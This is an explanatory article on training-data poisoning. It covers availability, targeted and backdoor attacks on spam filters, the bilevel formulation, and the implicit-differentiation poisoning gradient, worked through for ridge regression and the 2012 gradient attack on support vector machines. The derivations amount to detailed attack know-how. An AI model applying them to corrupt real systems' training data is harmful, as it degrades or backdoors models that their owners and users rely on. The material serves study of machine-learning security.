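# Gradient-based data poisoning and attacks built for particular learning algorithms, from support vector machines to neural networks

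## Training-data attacks and support vector machines: the background

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. A learning algorithm fits a model to a set of examples, so anyone who can add or alter examples can change the model without access to the computer it runs on. Many systems are vulnerable because they gather data from outsiders. A company may retrain its spam filter every week on the mail its staff received, some of which comes from spammers. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of web repositories and honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract intruders), which collect malware for training and so let malware writers contribute to the training set.

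Evasion, the more familiar kind of attack, alters the input at test time, after training, and leaves the model unchanged. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who suspects that a filter reacts to the word "cheap" and writes "che4p" instead, which may get the message through. Poisoning changes the filter itself, and therefore how it treats messages that the attacker never wrote and may never see. It is also harder to direct towards a particular result. Someone who evades a model can try an input, look at the verdict and try again, while someone who poisons it has to choose the data before training and, to choose well, must predict how training will respond to them.

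### Three aims, shown on a spam filter

An *availability attack*, also called indiscriminate poisoning, raises a model's overall error on test data until the model is no longer worth using. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed one against the spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word based on how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a message. The attack emails contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. They were correctly labelled as spam in the training data, so ordinary words got more spam-like scores and legitimate mail began to look like spam. After 101 such emails were added to 10,000 training emails, the filter would have been useless to most users.

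In a *targeted attack*, the attacker cares about only one or a few chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid out of a client's inbox. The contractor sends the client spam full of words that the bid will probably contain, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. The attack took hundreds of messages but did not require a copy of the bid. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the twenty emails tested.

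A *backdoor attack* makes the model misbehave only when an input carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) reports two filters, each trained on data with a different trigger planted in it. The attack succeeded on 100% of test emails with the first trigger and 99.36% with the second, while results on ordinary mail stayed close to those of clean filters. In *SpamDam* (2024), the attack instead caused false alarms. The researchers inserted well-known brand names into spam reported to a text-message filter, which then flagged harmless messages that mentioned the brand.

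Availability attacks are the easiest of these to notice because they lower accuracy on all inputs, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) observes that routine performance monitoring usually catches them. An owner who tests a backdoored filter on clean mail, however, sees nothing wrong. The meaning of "availability" has shifted slightly over time. Nelson and colleagues classed their attack on the single bid as an availability attack because legitimate mail went missing, whereas NIST reserves the term for general degradation and treats targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations.

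### What the attacker knows and controls

The significance of a poisoning result depends heavily on what the attacker knew. There are four main things to know: the training data; the features, or how the system turns an email or an image into numbers; the learner, or the algorithm and its settings; and the parameters of the trained model. An attacker who knows the first three can usually run the training and obtain the parameters, up to any randomness in training. A *white-box* attack assumes full knowledge and a *black-box* attack assumes little or none. There are many "grey-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the learner and the features but has only data similar to the training data.

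An attacker may be able to set a training example's features, its label, or both, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classify attacks this way in their survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. The attackers in the SpamBayes study could write any email body but not the headers, and everything they sent entered the training set as spam. Often the attacker doesn't assign the labels. For example, an attacker can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software then labels it. This is why researchers are interested in *clean-label attacks*, in which the poisoning points (the examples that the attacker has added or altered) carry labels that a human checker would accept.

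The attacker also controls the number of poisoning points, the third factor, which is called the *poisoning budget*. Papers usually give it as a share, which can be measured against either the clean data or the whole training set. If an attacker adds 100 points to 1,000 clean ones, the budget is 10% of the clean data but 9.1% of the whole set. The gap grows quickly with the budget, and an attacker who adds as many points as there are clean ones has a budget of 100% by the first measure and 50% by the second. The two measures agree when the attacker alters existing examples, because the size of the set doesn't change. This is the case in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which defines the poisoned fraction as ε = M/N, where M of the N examples are poisoned.

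Even when stated carefully, the share of poisoned training data can understate the size of an attack. In the SpamBayes experiments, dictionary emails that made up 2% of the messages contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the number of messages is still more visible. That may be true for a person glancing at an inbox, but a program that counted words would have little trouble detecting the attack.

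Most attacks that use a learner's mathematics are white-box, at least in their first version, though hardly anybody claims that this is realistic. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but adopt it to estimate the worst case. A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less, while a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance will fail once the attacker learns what was hidden. Engineers have long distrusted security that depends on secrecy, and Biggio and colleagues argue similarly in their 2014 chapter that designers of learning systems may rely on secrets but have to justify them.

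A white-box experiment measures the damage done by the best attack the researchers found, so the true worst case may be worse unless they can prove that no better attack exists. White-box figures can also overstate what an outsider would achieve, and there is no general rule for how much. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that, in at least one setting, an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data is strictly weaker than one who also knows the particular training set. The setting is feature selection with LASSO, a form of linear regression that discards most input variables, on normally distributed data. Attackers who lack the real data can build their poison on a stand-in, called a *surrogate*, and hope that it works on the original.

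### The support vector machine

The support vector machine, or SVM, is a method for sorting examples into two classes. Write each example as a list of numbers x, with a label y that is +1 or −1. In the simplest version the machine learns a list of weights w and an offset b, and computes

f(x) = w·x + b,

where w·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. If f(x) is zero or more the machine answers +1, and otherwise −1. With two features the points where f(x) = 0 form a straight line, with more features a flat surface (a hyperplane), and training consists in finding a good place for it.

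If a line can separate two groups of points, so can many other lines. The SVM chooses the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest points on either side, and this distance is the *margin*. If we scale w and b so that the nearest points have f(x) = +1 or −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a wider margin means a shorter w.

Real data are seldom so tidy, and the machine has to tolerate some points on the wrong side of the margin, or of the line itself. It charges for them through the *hinge loss*,

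max(0, 1 − y f(x)).

The product y f(x) is positive when the machine gets an example right, and it grows with the distance from the line. An example at y f(x) = 1.7 costs nothing. One at 0.4 costs 0.6, although the machine classifies it correctly, because it lies inside the margin, and one at −0.5, on the wrong side of the line, costs 1.5. Training then means choosing w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

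The first term favours a wide margin, and the second adds up the violations over all training examples. The constant C, which the user chooses before training, sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A small C allows more violations in order to keep the margin wide, while a large C shifts the line to accommodate individual examples, including any poisoning points.

There is a second way to write the same problem, the *dual*, and attacks on SVMs depend on it. Its unknowns are one weight αᵢ for each training example, in place of w. The machine minimises

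½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

under two conditions: every αᵢ lies between 0 and C, and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0, so that the two classes carry equal total weight. The trained machine is then

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b.

K is the *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two examples are. The linear kernel is the dot product K(x, z) = x·z, which gives the straight line again, with w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Other kernels allow curved boundaries, which are needed when, for example, one class surrounds the other. The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov write as K(x, z) = exp(−(γ/2)‖x − z‖²). It equals 1 when the two examples are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Using a kernel is equivalent to mapping the examples into a space with more dimensions and drawing a flat boundary there, but without having to compute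 the mapping.

A single training example xᵢ contributes αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) directly to f(x), where αᵢ cannot exceed C. With the RBF kernel, this contribution is never larger than C and is negligible far from xᵢ. With the linear kernel, K grows with the size of xᵢ, so an attacker can raise the maximum contribution by moving the point outwards.

Once training ends, every example belongs to one of three groups (ties apart):

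| Group | Position | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Margin support vectors | exactly on the margin, y f(x) = 1 | between 0 and C |
| Error support vectors | violating the margin, y f(x) < 1 | equal to C |
| Reserve points | beyond the margin, y f(x) > 1 | 0 |

The *support vectors*, the examples with a non-zero weight, determine the boundary, and in many problems they are a small part of the data. An error support vector may lie on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the correct side but too close to it. Reserve points do not affect the solution, so deleting them all and retraining gives the same boundary. An attacker therefore gains nothing from a poisoning point that ends up in reserve.

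### Attacks that use the learner's own equations

An attack is *algorithm-specific* when the attacker uses the equations the learner solves to work out how it will respond to a change in the data. The dictionary attack is a modest example. Nelson and colleagues saw from the scoring formulas of SpamBayes that adding a word to an attack email does not change the scores of other words, and that a message's spam score never falls when the score of one of its words rises. They could therefore conclude, without a search, that an attacker who knows nothing about the coming mail should include every possible word.

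With an SVM the reasoning is harder, because the examples interact. Moving one support vector also changes the weights of the others, but the attacker can calculate those changes. If a poisoning point moves by a very small amount and no example changes group, four conditions must still hold: the margin support vectors sit at exactly y f(x) = 1, the error support vectors keep the weight C, the reserve points keep the weight 0, and the weighted labels add up to zero. These conditions form a set of linear equations for the changes in the weights and in b. By solving them, the attacker can work out where the boundary will go, and so which direction to move the point to do more harm. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov built their attack on this calculation.

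A clerk who randomly mislabels one email in twenty damages the training set without knowing anything about the learner. An attacker can make the same kind of errors on purpose. NIST lists this label flipping as a simple black-box attack, but warns that ruining a model may take a large percentage of poisoned examples. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, adds that random flips can do far less damage than the best possible choice of labels, though finding that choice is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large datasets. Random flips are therefore the natural baseline for a cleverer attack. If knowing the learner's equations helps, an attacker should be able to do clearly more damage with the same number of poisoning points.

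Early work on poisoning, from about 2006 to 2010, dealt with simple models in spam filtering and network intrusion detection. The 2012 paper examined whether the support vector machine, a more complex and then very popular classifier, was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. The International Conference on Machine Learning, where the paper first appeared, gave it the Test of Time Award in 2022, and the committee judged that it had begun the thorough study of the problem, according to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022). The committee had 244 papers from the 2012 conference to choose from, according to the University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov holds a chair.

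## Poisoning as a problem within a problem, and the gradient through training

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov worked out how a support vector machine's solution shifts when one training point moves slightly. The same calculation generalises to many other learners. It starts from a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem with a second one inside it. The attacker optimises the data, while the learner optimises its parameters on the data it receives.

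Suppose the attacker adds a single poisoning point, with features x_c and label y_c, to a clean training set D. Let w stand for the model's parameters, 𝓛 for the objective that training minimises, and L for the loss on a separate set of clean examples, the validation set. The attacker wants to

maximise L(w*) over x_c,

where w* minimises 𝓛(D ∪ {(x_c, y_c)}, w) over w.

Training the model is the *inner problem*, and choosing the poisoning point x_c is the *outer problem*. The poisoning point appears only in the inner problem and affects L by changing w*, so an attacker has to train a model on a candidate point to find out how harmful it is.

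The validation loss stands in for the error on future data, which the attacker cannot see. A loss is more useful here than a count of mistakes, because the count usually stays the same when a poison point moves slightly, so the attacker can't use it to decide where to move the point next. But the loss can rise while the error barely changes. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) attacked the Spambase spam dataset, increasing the poison from 5% to 20% of the size of the clean training set. The loss they were maximising, measured on the clean training data, rose from about 908 to 998, but the drop in test accuracy grew only from 26.0 to 26.7 percentage points.

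An attacker with a different aim needs to change only the outer problem. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) set up a targeted attack by minimising the loss on one chosen test input paired with the label the attacker wants. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) wanted a digit classifier to read 8s as 3s, so they labelled the 8s in their validation set as 3s and minimised the loss on those images.

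Like earlier researchers, Muñoz-González and colleagues simplify the problem by optimising one poisoning point at a time, cycling through the set if there are several, and by fixing each point's label beforehand. A class label cannot change by a small amount, so it has no gradient. In regression the label is a number, and *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) describes an attack on linear regression that adjusts it together with the features.

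### An example with one weight

Ridge regression fits a line to data and penalises steep slopes. Take the simplest case, with one weight w and no intercept, and clean training points at (1, 1) and (2, 2). The attacker adds a third point at x with the label −2. Training then minimises

½(w − 1)² + ½(2w − 2)² + ½(wx + 2)² + ½w².

The derivative with respect to w is zero when w(6 + x²) = 5 − 2x, so the trained weight is

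w(x) = (5 − 2x)/(6 + x²).

Let the validation set be the single point (1, 1), which gives L = ½(w − 1)². Without any poison, w is 5/6, a little below 1 because of the penalty, and the loss is 0.014. Most bilevel problems have no formula for w*, but here the attacker can see the whole landscape:

| Position of the poisoning point, x | Trained weight, w | Validation loss, L |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.236 | 0.292 |
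| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.833 | 0.014 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.163 |
| 1.5 | 0.242 | 0.287 |
| 6 | −0.167 | 0.681 |
| 20 | −0.086 | 0.590 |

The poisoned point does the most damage at x = 6. Moving it farther out gives it more leverage over the fitted line, but a line through the origin and (x, −2) has slope −2/x, which gets flatter as x grows. Beyond x = 6, this flattening outweighs the added leverage. Far out in either direction, w approaches zero and the loss approaches 0.5.

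At x = −1 the attack backfires. The line through the origin and (−1, −2) has slope 2, so the point raises w just enough to cancel the effect of the ridge penalty. The model now predicts the validation point perfectly, which it did not do before the attack.

Suppose the attacker cannot see the table and moves the point uphill in small steps. Starting from x = 1, the point reaches x = 6. Starting from x = −2, it moves left, away from the minimum at −1, and continues towards minus infinity while the loss rises towards 0.5 without reaching it. If the system accepted only values between −10 and 10, the ascent would stop at −10 with a loss of 0.292, less than half the maximum loss on the other side of the minimum. An attack that starts exactly at −1 never moves, because the slope there is zero.

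### Convex training, non-convex attack

The training problem in this example is easy because, for any fixed x, it is a parabola in w with one minimum. But the attacker varies x, and as x increases the loss falls and then rises. Convexity in w therefore does not guarantee that the attacker's problem in x is easy to solve.

The reason is that the condition for w contains the product wx², which makes the condition non-linear once x is a variable too. The same thing happens in larger models. Costa and colleagues prove that logistic regression with a ridge penalty has exactly one solution for any training set, but show that the attacker's problem is still non-convex because the poisoning features multiply the coefficients. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, note that bilevel problems of this kind are strongly NP-hard, so nobody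 expects a fast method that always finds the best attack. Gradient methods find local optima, and running them from several starting points helps. In the ridge example, two starts, one on each side of −1, would be enough, but nobody knows how many are needed with fifty features.

Costa and colleagues tried to measure how much local methods miss. A local solver with five random starts took less than a second on average on seven of their eight datasets. They then ran a global solver 128 times, allowing an hour per run and covering four budgets and four versions of the problem on each dataset. No run could certify that it had found the best attack, but the solver produced upper limits on the loss. On Spambase at the 5% budget, the limit was 6% above the loss from the best attack found, so the local method cannot have missed much there. On a breast-cancer dataset at the same budget, the limit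 was 62% above, so a much more damaging attack may exist, or the limit may be loose.

### Deriving the poisoning gradient

Each step of the ascent requires the slope for every feature of the poisoning point. Estimating these slopes by slightly changing one feature at a time and retraining would take 784 training runs per step for a 784-pixel image. *Implicit differentiation* computes all of them from a single trained model.

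Let the model have p parameters and the poisoning point m features. The symbol ∇w denotes the list of derivatives with respect to the parameters, and ∇x the list with respect to the features of x_c. By the chain rule, the loss changes with x_c at the rate at which the parameters change, multiplied by the effect of the parameters on the loss:

∇x L = (dw*/dx_c)ᵀ ∇w L.

The second factor is easy, since it is the ordinary gradient of the validation loss. The first asks how the outcome of training depends on one training point. Without a formula for w*, the attacker can use something that every trained model of this kind satisfies. At a minimum the training objective is flat:

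∇w 𝓛(x_c, w*) = 0.

This is the *stationarity condition*. It holds for the current x_c, and after x_c moves and the model is retrained it holds again. Its left side therefore stays at zero along the whole path, and so its total derivative with respect to x_c is zero. That derivative has two parts, one from the direct effect of x_c and one from the change in the parameters:

∇x∇w 𝓛 + (dw*/dx_c)ᵀ ∇²w 𝓛 = 0.

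Here ∇²w 𝓛 is the *Hessian*, the p × p table of second derivatives, which describes how the training objective curves. The mixed term ∇x∇w 𝓛 is an m × p table of how each feature of the poisoning point changes each entry of the training gradient. Solving for the unknown factor gives

(dw*/dx_c)ᵀ = −(∇x∇w 𝓛)(∇²w 𝓛)⁻¹,

and putting this into the chain rule gives the *poisoning gradient*:

∇x L = −(∇x∇w 𝓛)(∇²w 𝓛)⁻¹ ∇w L.

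The factors in the product, from left to right, measure how strongly a small move of the point pushes on the parameters, how far the parameters shift in response, and how much that shift worsens the validation loss. Researchers also call the product a *hypergradient*, meaning the gradient of an outer problem. Muñoz-González and colleagues add a term for cases where the poisoning point enters the validation loss directly, as it does in a kernel machine, whose prediction formula contains the support vectors.

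In the ridge example, each factor is a single number. The training gradient is w(6 + x²) + 2x − 5, so the mixed term is 2xw + 2 and the Hessian is 6 + x². At x = 1, where w = 3/7, these equal 20/7 and 7, which gives dw/dx = −20/49. The validation gradient is w − 1 = −4/7. The poisoning gradient is (−20/49)(−4/7), or about 0.233. It is positive, so the attacker should increase x. A step of 0.5 should add about 0.117 to the validation loss if the slope stays constant. The loss actually rises by 0.124, from 0.163 to 0.287.

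The full attack repeats this step until the loss stops rising. Each time, the attacker trains the model, computes the gradient and moves the point along it. If the point leaves the range of allowed values, the attacker moves it to the nearest allowed position. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) choose the length of each step with a search of up to 20 iterations and report that their method typically needs about a hundred steps. In a poisoning attack, the attacker must retrain the model for every position the search tries.

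### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum. If training stops early, the stationarity condition does not hold and the formula no longer describes the trained model. Suppose the poison in the ridge example is at x = 1, and training starts from a steep slope and stops at w = 1.1 instead of continuing to 3/7. The formula then gives about −0.06, so the attacker moves the point left, towards the position where it does no harm. Software always stops at some finite accuracy, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that loose stopping rules can make the gradient too imprecise to use.

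When an objective is convex, any flat point is a global minimum. A neural network's objective has many minima, as well as flat points that are not minima, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. Poison built for one minimum may fail if training reaches another. To reduce this risk, the attack in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) restarts the network from fresh parameters every few updates.

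Smoothness matters because the formula uses second derivatives. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume that the first and second derivatives of the training loss are Lipschitz-continuous, meaning they never change faster than some fixed rate. The hinge loss has a corner, so the derivation holds for the support vector machine only between the points where a training example changes group. A decision tree has no gradient, so Demontis and colleagues suggest attacking a smooth surrogate instead.

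The features also have to vary continuously, and many do not. An email either contains a given word or doesn't, but a gradient step may set that feature to 0.4. Costa and colleagues face this problem with their breast-cancer data, in which doctors' scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10. They let the poisoning points take values in between, so some of the points could never occur in real data. Giving the attacker these extra options cannot lower the highest achievable loss. The global optimum of the relaxed problem is therefore an upper limit on the loss from realistic attacks, but a local solution may not be.

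Finally, the Hessian must have an inverse. It has none when the training objective is completely flat in some direction, so that training has many equally good solutions. For example, if a dataset records the same measurement in two columns and the model has no ridge penalty, only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, and the data cannot determine how to divide it. There is then no unique solution whose movement can be calculated. For a convex loss, a ridge penalty λ‖w‖² solves this problem by adding 2λ to the curvature in every direction. Even when the inverse exists, dividing by the tiny curvature of a nearly flat direction magnifies any error in the rest of the calculation. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022), which applies the method to control systems, replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse, a least-squares substitute that exists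 for every matrix. The attack can then still run, but the paper's guarantee that each solution is optimal for a linear approximation of the problem requires a proper inverse.

Even when all these conditions hold, the attacker may be solving the wrong inner problem. The formula assumes that the strength of the ridge penalty is fixed, but a careful defender may retune it after the data change. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues modeled this retuning, giving the defender a small trusted dataset to tune on. As they added poison, the chosen penalty grew and dampened the poison's effect, so they consider the earlier estimates, which held the penalty constant, too pessimistic about the learner's robustness.

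### The cost of the inverse

For a model with p parameters, computing and inverting the Hessian takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². A linear model with 1,000 weights needs a table of a million numbers and roughly a billion operations, which a laptop handles easily. For a network with a million parameters, each update of a single poisoning point would need a table of 10¹² numbers, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and around 10¹⁸ operations. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) calls direct inversion impractical even for problems of moderate size.

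Much of this cost is avoidable, because the attacker needs the inverse only in a product with one vector. Muñoz-González and colleagues, following earlier work, first solve the linear system

(∇²w 𝓛) v = ∇w L

for the vector v, and then compute ∇x L = −(∇x∇w 𝓛) v. The result is the same, and no step produces the inverse itself. The vector v does not depend on which poisoning point the attacker wants to move, so one solution serves all of them as long as the model stays the same.

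The *conjugate gradient method* solves such a system by improving an approximate solution step by step, and each step only needs the product of the Hessian and some vector z. This product is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction z. The attacker can therefore approximate it by computing the gradient at w and at w + hz, for a small number h, and dividing the difference by h. This takes two gradient calculations and avoids building the Hessian, which has p² entries. Automatic differentiation software can also compute the product exactly, in similar time, by differentiating the single number zᵀ∇w 𝓛. The mixed term can be handled in the same way.

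With these savings, according to Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, time grows in proportion to (T + √κ)p, where T is the number of training steps needed to reach the minimum and κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Apart from the space for the poisoning points, memory grows only in proportion to p, so storing a million parameters is not a problem. The term T remains because the attacker still has to train to the end before every step of the attack, which is the slowest part for a large network. Later methods stop training early and differentiate through the steps taken. Work on computing these gradients more efficiently continues. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) includes the poisoning of a handwritten-digit classifier among its applications, in the same bilevel form.

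### Three gradients that are easy to confuse

Training, evasion and poisoning can all follow the gradient of a loss, and descriptions of "gradient-based attacks" often don't make clear which gradient is meant. The three differ in which variables change and which are held fixed.

Training uses the learner's gradient, ∇w 𝓛, to update the parameters while the data stay fixed. In the ridge example with the poison at x = 1, this gradient is −3 at w = 0. Training moves w against the gradient, so w increases until the gradient reaches zero at w = 3/7. An attacker who only supplies data can change this gradient only through that data.

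The evasion gradient measures how the loss changes as a test input moves while the parameters stay fixed, so computing it involves no training. For the trained model with w = 3/7 and the test point (1, 1), the loss changes with the input at a rate of w(w − 1), about −0.245, so lowering the input makes the prediction worse.

In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker moves a training point, and the model's parameters change in response. Demontis and colleagues use the same ascent procedure for evasion and poisoning, changing only the gradient. They consider the poisoning gradient harder to derive because it has to capture how the model changes as the point moves.

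An attacker who moves a poisoning point along the evasion gradient can stop too early. This approach assumes that a training example the model fits badly must be doing damage. In the ridge example, an attacker who starts at x = 1 and retrains after each small step first moves the point right, and the correct gradient also points that way. The point stops at x = 2.5, where the trained weight is zero. The line is then flat, so moving the point sideways no longer changes the error on it. The validation loss there is 0.5, but the poisoning gradient still points right, towards a loss of 0.681.

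## The gradient attack on support vector machines

The 2012 attack adds one point to the training set of a support vector machine and moves it, step by step, to a place where it does more harm. Biggio and colleagues fix its label y_c beforehand. They call the class with that label the *attacking class* and the other one the *attacked class*. In a machine that tells 7s from 1s, for example, a point labelled 1 that sits among the 7s mostly costs the machine its 7s. The attacker draws a validation set of clean examples from the same source as the training data and looks for the position x_c that maximises the hinge loss on it:

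L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)).

Here k runs over the validation examples, and f is the machine trained on the clean data plus the poisoning point.

Because the hinge loss has a corner, Biggio and colleagues start from the optimality conditions of the dual problem rather than from second derivatives of the training objective. They assume that no example changes group during a step.

### How the machine responds to a small move

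For each example i, let gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1, the amount by which the example clears the margin. In terms of the dual weights,

gᵢ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ αⱼ + yᵢ b − 1, with Qᵢⱼ = yᵢ yⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Suppose the attacker moves one feature of x_c by a tiny amount, and let a prime mark the resulting rate of change. Only the margin support vectors can change their weights, and they have to do it in a way that keeps gᵢ at zero. For every margin support vector i, therefore,

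Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ α′ⱼ + yᵢ b′ + α_c qᵢ = 0,

and because the weighted labels must still add up to zero,

Σⱼ yⱼ α′ⱼ = 0,

where j runs over the margin support vectors and qᵢ = yᵢ y_c K′(xᵢ, x_c) is the rate at which the poisoning point's kernel term changes. The term α_c qᵢ is the push that the move gives to example i. The other terms are the adjustments that cancel it. These equations suit a poisoning point that is itself an error support vector, as a badly mislabelled point usually is, so that α_c stays at C.

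With s margin support vectors, this makes s + 1 linear equations for s + 1 unknowns: the s changes in weight and the change in b. Only the push depends on which feature the attacker moves, so the attacker inverts one matrix and reuses it for all the features. Let S be the table of Qᵢⱼ for the margin support vectors, y the list of their labels and q the list of pushes. With v = S⁻¹y and ζ = yᵀv, the solution is

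b′ = −(α_c/ζ) vᵀq,

α′ = −α_c (S⁻¹ − vvᵀ/ζ) q.

Cauwenberghs and Poggio, in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, had earlier used equations of the same kind to add examples to a trained machine one at a time. Biggio and colleagues use them to predict what a change in the data will do to examples outside the training set. For a validation example k,

g′ₖ = Σⱼ Qₖⱼ α′ⱼ + yₖ b′ + α_c qₖ.

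The last term is the direct effect of the moved point on example k, while the other two come from the reweighted margin support vectors and the shifted offset. Only validation examples that violate the margin contribute to the hinge loss, and each contributes −gₖ. Adding these up and substituting the solution gives the poisoning gradient, one feature at a time:

L′ = −α_c Σₖ (Mₖ q + qₖ), with Mₖ = −Qₖ(S⁻¹ − vvᵀ/ζ) − yₖ vᵀ/ζ,

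where Qₖ is the list of values Qₖⱼ. The matrix to invert has one row per margin support vector, so its size does not depend on the number of features, and with an RBF kernel the attacker never has to write down the infinitely many parameters that the machine implicitly has.

### Seven points on a line

A small case is enough to test the assumption that every example stays in its group. A support vector machine with C = 1 is trained on three examples at x = +1, labelled +, and three at x = −1, labelled −. The trained machine has w = 1 and b = 0, and all six examples lie exactly on the margin. An attacker then adds a seventh point at x_c, labelled −.

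| Poisoning point, x_c | w | b | f(+1) | Hinge loss at x = +1 | Weight of the poisoning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The boundary does not move as x_c goes from 0 to 4. The poisoning point violates the margin and has the maximum weight of 1, so each unit it moves to the right would lower w by 1. Training offsets this by adding half a unit of weight to the positive examples and half a unit to the negative ones, which together raise w by 1. At x_c = 4 the three positive examples reach their joint limit of 3, so training can no longer compensate. They become error support vectors, and from 4 to 5 the solution is w = 5 − x_c and b = 4 − x_c. Past 4.5 the machine misclassifies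 all three. At 5 the slope w is zero and the machine classifies every input as negative. Beyond 5, w and b stay the same, because the poisoning point now lies on the margin and its weight falls as 6/(1 + x_c), just enough to offset the greater distance.

The attack normally starts from a copy of an attacked example, here x = 1. The gradient there is zero, so the ascent stops at once and does no harm, although the same point placed at 5 would ruin the machine. An attacker who started at 4.2 would follow the gradient to 5. The gradient at x = 1 is correct, but it gives no information about what happens after the next change of group.

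A step that crosses such a change also changes the loss by a different amount than the gradient predicts. At x_c = 4.9, the hinge loss at x = +1 is 1.8 and grows at a rate of 2, so a step of 0.5 should increase it by 1. It increases by only 0.2, because the poisoning point becomes a margin support vector at x_c = 5 and the loss stops growing there.

In this example, the limit on feature values determines whether an attack with a single point succeeds. If the system rejects inputs above 4, no position of the point makes the machine misclassify any of the six clean examples, but if the limit is 5, one point can ruin its accuracy.

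The one-dimensional example exaggerates the flat stretch. For the linear kernel, w changes by y_c α_c times the part of the move that is perpendicular to every line joining two margin support vectors. The rest of the move has no effect on w because the weights of the margin support vectors adjust to cancel it. In one dimension, one margin support vector on each side is enough to cancel any move. In images of 784 pixels, 100 training examples can span at most 99 of these directions, which leaves at least 685 in which moving the poisoning point changes w. Many of those are useless to the attacker, such as corner pixels that are black in every digit, but a completely flat stretch is much less likely than in one dimension. Cauwenberghs and Poggio found a related geometric result for removing a point from a trained machine, where the effect on that point's own classification depends on its distance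 from its projection onto the margin support vectors.

### A missing minus sign

L is the sum of the −gₖ, so its gradient is minus the sum of the g′ₖ. The final formula in the 2012 paper omits this minus sign, as does the corresponding formula in the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues. In the seven-point example, when x_c = 4.5, the only margin support vectors are the negative examples, which we can treat as one point at −1 with a maximum weight of 3. Then S = 1, v = −1 and ζ = 1, and for a validation example at x = +1 both Mₖq and qₖ equal −1. The printed formula therefore gives −2, but in the table the loss rises at a rate of +2. Gradient ascent with the printed formula would move the point back towards 4, where it is harmless.

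It is probably a slip in the write-up, because the errors in the published experiments rise as the attack proceeds. The conference version of the paper also omits a factor ζ from the solution of the linear system, but the paper's other online version includes it.

Demontis and colleagues print the gradient with the minus sign, but the weight α_c in their formula must carry the sign of the poisoning point's label. With the plain dual weight, which is never negative, the formula gives the correct direction for poisoning points labelled + and the opposite direction for those labelled −. Their formula has a practical advantage over the 2012 solution, which begins by inverting S. On the flat stretch of the example, S has no inverse because the margin positions +1 and −1 produce identical rows. Demontis and colleagues invert the whole system, including the row for the labels, and that system still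 has a unique solution.

### Linear and curved boundaries

The kernel enters the gradient through the derivative K′, so switching kernels means replacing one expression. For the linear kernel, the derivatives of K(xᵢ, x_c) with respect to all features of x_c form the list

xᵢ,

and for the RBF kernel they form the list

γ K(xᵢ, x_c)(xᵢ − x_c).

The linear expression does not contain x_c, so an error support vector has the same gradient wherever it is, as long as the groups and the set of violating validation examples stay the same. The validation loss is therefore piecewise linear in the position of that point. The attack increases the loss along a straight line until it reaches the boundary of a linear piece, then changes direction or stops.

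With the RBF kernel, the gradient that each data point contributes at the poisoning point first grows with the distance between them and then shrinks. It is largest at a distance of 1/√γ, which is about 1.4 for γ = 0.5. At a distance of 5 it has dropped to about 1% of that maximum, so a poisoning point far from all the data has almost no gradient to follow.

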